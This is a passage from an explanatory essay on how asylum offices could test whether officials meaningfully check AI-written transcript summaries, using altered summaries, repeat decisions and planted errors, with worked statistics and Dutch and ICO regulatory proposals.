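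The comparison with airports has limits. Software can easily add thousands of guns to X-ray images, but a specialist has to read a whole transcript before she can plant a convincing omission. Two officials may also disagree about whether the missing passage mattered, while everyone agrees that a gun in a bag is a threat.

### Altered summaries

The office can test whether wording influences decisions by writing two accurate summaries of the same transcript that contain the same facts but emphasize different ones. One version might begin, "She described two arrests, in March and May (pages 12, 30 and 41)." The other might begin, "She dated her arrest to March on page 12 and to May on page 30," and mention only in its last line that she later described two arrests. People who know the transcript should confirm that both versions are accurate and complete. The office then gives each official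 the transcript and one version chosen at random, and compares the share of claims granted in each group.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that officials grant 62 of 100 claims with the first version and 48 of 100 with the second. The difference is 14 percentage points. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.14,

so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 28 points. The wording may have had almost no effect, or it may have decided more than a quarter of the claims.

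If the true difference is 14 points, at least 14% of these claims would have had a different result under the other version. The share would be higher if the emphasis moved some officials in the opposite direction. Because both versions contain the same facts, officials can't defend the difference by saying that one summary included something the other left out. This makes the result easier to interpret than an override rate.

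A larger test with the same grant rates would give a much clearer answer.

| Claims in each group | 95% interval for a difference of 14 points |
|---|---|
| 50 | −5 to 33 |
| 100 | 0 to 28 |
| 400 | 7 to 21 |
| 1,000 | 10 to 18 |

Detecting smaller effects requires even larger groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between grant rates of 55% and 50%, an office would need about 1,560 claims in each group. Reading the transcripts for both groups at 75 minutes each would take 3,900 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one official. A small audit that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have had too few claims to detect one.

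A small test gives a more precise result if the office uses the same files for both versions. Each file goes to two officials, one with each version, so the comparison is no longer blurred by some claims being much stronger than others. Suppose that in 24 of 100 files only the official with the favourable wording grants the claim, and in ten only the other official does. The difference is still 14 points, but the interval narrows to between 3 and 25.

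An altered-summary test can't detect a fault that both versions share. If both leave out page 41, officials in both groups may refuse the claim for the same bad reason, and the test will show no difference between them. The office could partly address this by adding a third group that receives only the transcript.

### Repeat decisions

In a repeat decision, a second person decides the same claim from the record, without seeing the summary or the first result. If the two decisions differ, the summary may have caused the difference, but two officials can also read the same transcript and disagree about whether to believe the claimant. The office therefore has to know how often officials disagree when neither has a summary.

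An office can test whether a summary affects decisions by giving each file to three officials. The first gets the summary and the transcript, and the other two get only the transcript. None of them knows what the others decided, and all have the same amount of time. The office then checks whether the first official agrees with a transcript-only official as often as the two transcript-only officials agree with each other.

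Suppose the officials who read only the transcript agree with each other on 80% of claims. If the summary readers agree with them on 79%, the summary seems to have had little effect on agreement. Without the 80% baseline, someone might have attributed all of the remaining 21% disagreement to the summary. If the summary readers agree with them on only 65%, the summary probably had a large effect.

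Sample size also matters. With 100 separate pairs of each kind, an observed drop from 80% to 79% could plausibly reflect a real drop of up to 12 points. For an observed drop from 80% to 65%, the interval would be about 3 to 27 points.

The office should also account for agreement by chance. If officials grant half of all claims, two who decided at random would agree 50% of the time. An agreement rate of 80% is then 30 points above chance and a rate of 65% is 15 points above, so the summary has halved the agreement beyond chance. If officials instead refuse 90% of claims, two who decided at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time, so 80% agreement would be no sign of shared judgment.

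A test can also give a reassuring result when an official relies entirely on the summary. In a simple model, each official who sees only the transcript reaches the answer that most of his colleagues would reach on 89% of claims, and his departures from it are unrelated to anyone else's. Two such officials agree about 80% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80. An official who never opens the transcript and always follows the summary will also agree with his colleagues about 80% of the time if the summary suggests the usual answer on 89% of claims.

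The comparison therefore can't distinguish this official from one who weighed the evidence himself. He would be much easier to catch with an altered summary, because he would follow whichever version he received. A planted error would also catch him more easily, because he has no transcript in front of him to check it against. High agreement also doesn't show that the decisions are right, since officials who skim may all miss page 41.

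### Keeping the tests away from real claims

The safest test uses closed files from claims the office has already decided. The transcripts are real, and the results can't affect the claimants. The office should remove identifying details and make sure nobody receives a claim they worked on before. It shouldn't treat the original decision as the correct answer, because the official who made it may also have missed something.

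With simulated files, the office can avoid using a real person's history and control what the transcript contains. For example, it could write two versions of an interview that differ only in the explanation on page 41. But invented interviews may be tidier than real ones, which would make them easier to summarize and check.

Officials may behave differently if they know that nobody's safety depends on the result, so an office may want to include some live claims. If it plants an error in one, it must hold the decision until someone has revealed and corrected the error. A second official who has not seen the false summary should then decide the claim from the beginning, because the first may keep the impression it gave him even after seeing the correction. The office must also remove the false summary from the claimant's file so that an appeal judge doesn't mistake it for evidence.

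This protects the claimant from a wrongful decision but makes her wait longer, and she might reasonably object to taking part in an experiment. Altered summaries raise a similar objection, even though both versions are accurate. If emphasis changes the decision on 14 claims in 100, some claimants will lose because of which version was used. Claimants already face that risk when a summarizer's wording varies between runs, but the office would now be exposing them to it deliberately. Closed files are therefore the better choice for most tests.

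### Officials who expect a test

An official who suspects that a summary contains a planted error will probably check it more closely than usual. A one-week audit that the office announces in advance may therefore show how well officials can check summaries, but not how well they normally do.

Keeping the tests secret would solve part of this problem but create others. Officials talk to each other, and a manager who hides tests from staff will find it harder to persuade them to report their own mistakes. It is better to tell officials that tests happen throughout the year, but not which files are tests. If this makes them read more carefully, they will read real claimants' files more carefully too. The detection rate will then describe how officials work under continuous testing, which is useful as long as the testing continues.

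The office also has to decide what share of the summaries should contain planted errors. Airport screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, and officials may likewise miss more errors when summaries are usually good. If a third of the summaries in a test contain serious errors, officials will soon learn to distrust them all, and the test will overestimate how many errors they catch in ordinary work. Planting errors at a rate close to the summarizer's own error rate would be more realistic, but the office would then need many more files to include 60 planted errors.

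Tests can also make officials more timid. The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. It thinks organizations can prevent this through how they conduct and explain the monitoring. An asylum office could give officials their individual results privately, as training, and publish only office-wide results.

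An office's average can hide differences between groups of claimants. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to the draft, mentions reviewers who follow the algorithm for one group of people but rely on their own insight for another. An office could look for this by spreading planted errors evenly across nationalities. But with 60 errors and three nationalities, each would have only 20. If officials found seven of the 20, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 18% to 57%, so the office would need several hundred planted errors for a useful comparison.

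### What regulators have proposed

The Dutch draft suggests recurring "mystery-shopping", in which an organization deliberately introduces misleading data or algorithmic outputs and checks whether reviewers detect the errors. It also suggests regularly having a reviewer make a decision entirely without the algorithm. That would become a repeat decision if a colleague decided the same case with the algorithm's help. The draft also mentions giving reviewers feedback on how accurately they handle the algorithm's outputs. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced on 31 July 2025 that the authority had turned the draft into guidelines.

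Respondents to the consultation proposed showing reviewers mixed results and asking them check questions, to stop the work from becoming routine. Check questions would take less effort than planted errors. After an official decides a claim, the system could ask him how many times the police arrested the claimant. If the summary mentions only two dates for one arrest, he needs to read page 41 to answer correctly. But officials would soon learn from a few such questions which kinds of facts to look up.

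The ICO's optional test of reviewers is also a form of mystery shopping. The ICO presumably means that the organization supplies misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI system. Its description is confusing because, read literally, it means that the organization supplies misleading information if the reviewer disagrees, which would never test a reviewer who agrees with everything.

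Neither regulator reports that anyone has run these tests on AI summaries, and it is unclear whether any court, asylum office or benefits agency has run them. Airport screening shows that an authority can run planted-error tests as part of ordinary work, but it doesn't show how well officials would do with a transcript.

Some authorities don't yet know whether the human involvement they report is meaningful. The Dutch tax administration told the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that people were involved in using more than three-quarters of its 100-plus tools for selecting cases that need extra attention. In August 2025, the regulator replied in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) that the tax administration must assess whether that involvement was meaningful, and asked for a plan by 1 December.

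The regulator also recommended comparing the cases these tools select with a random sample to see whether the tools select some groups too often. This would test the tools but not the employees who review the selected cases. To test those employees, the tax administration could plant errors in the reasons a tool gives for selecting a closed case, or have other employees review the same tax return without being told why the tool selected it.
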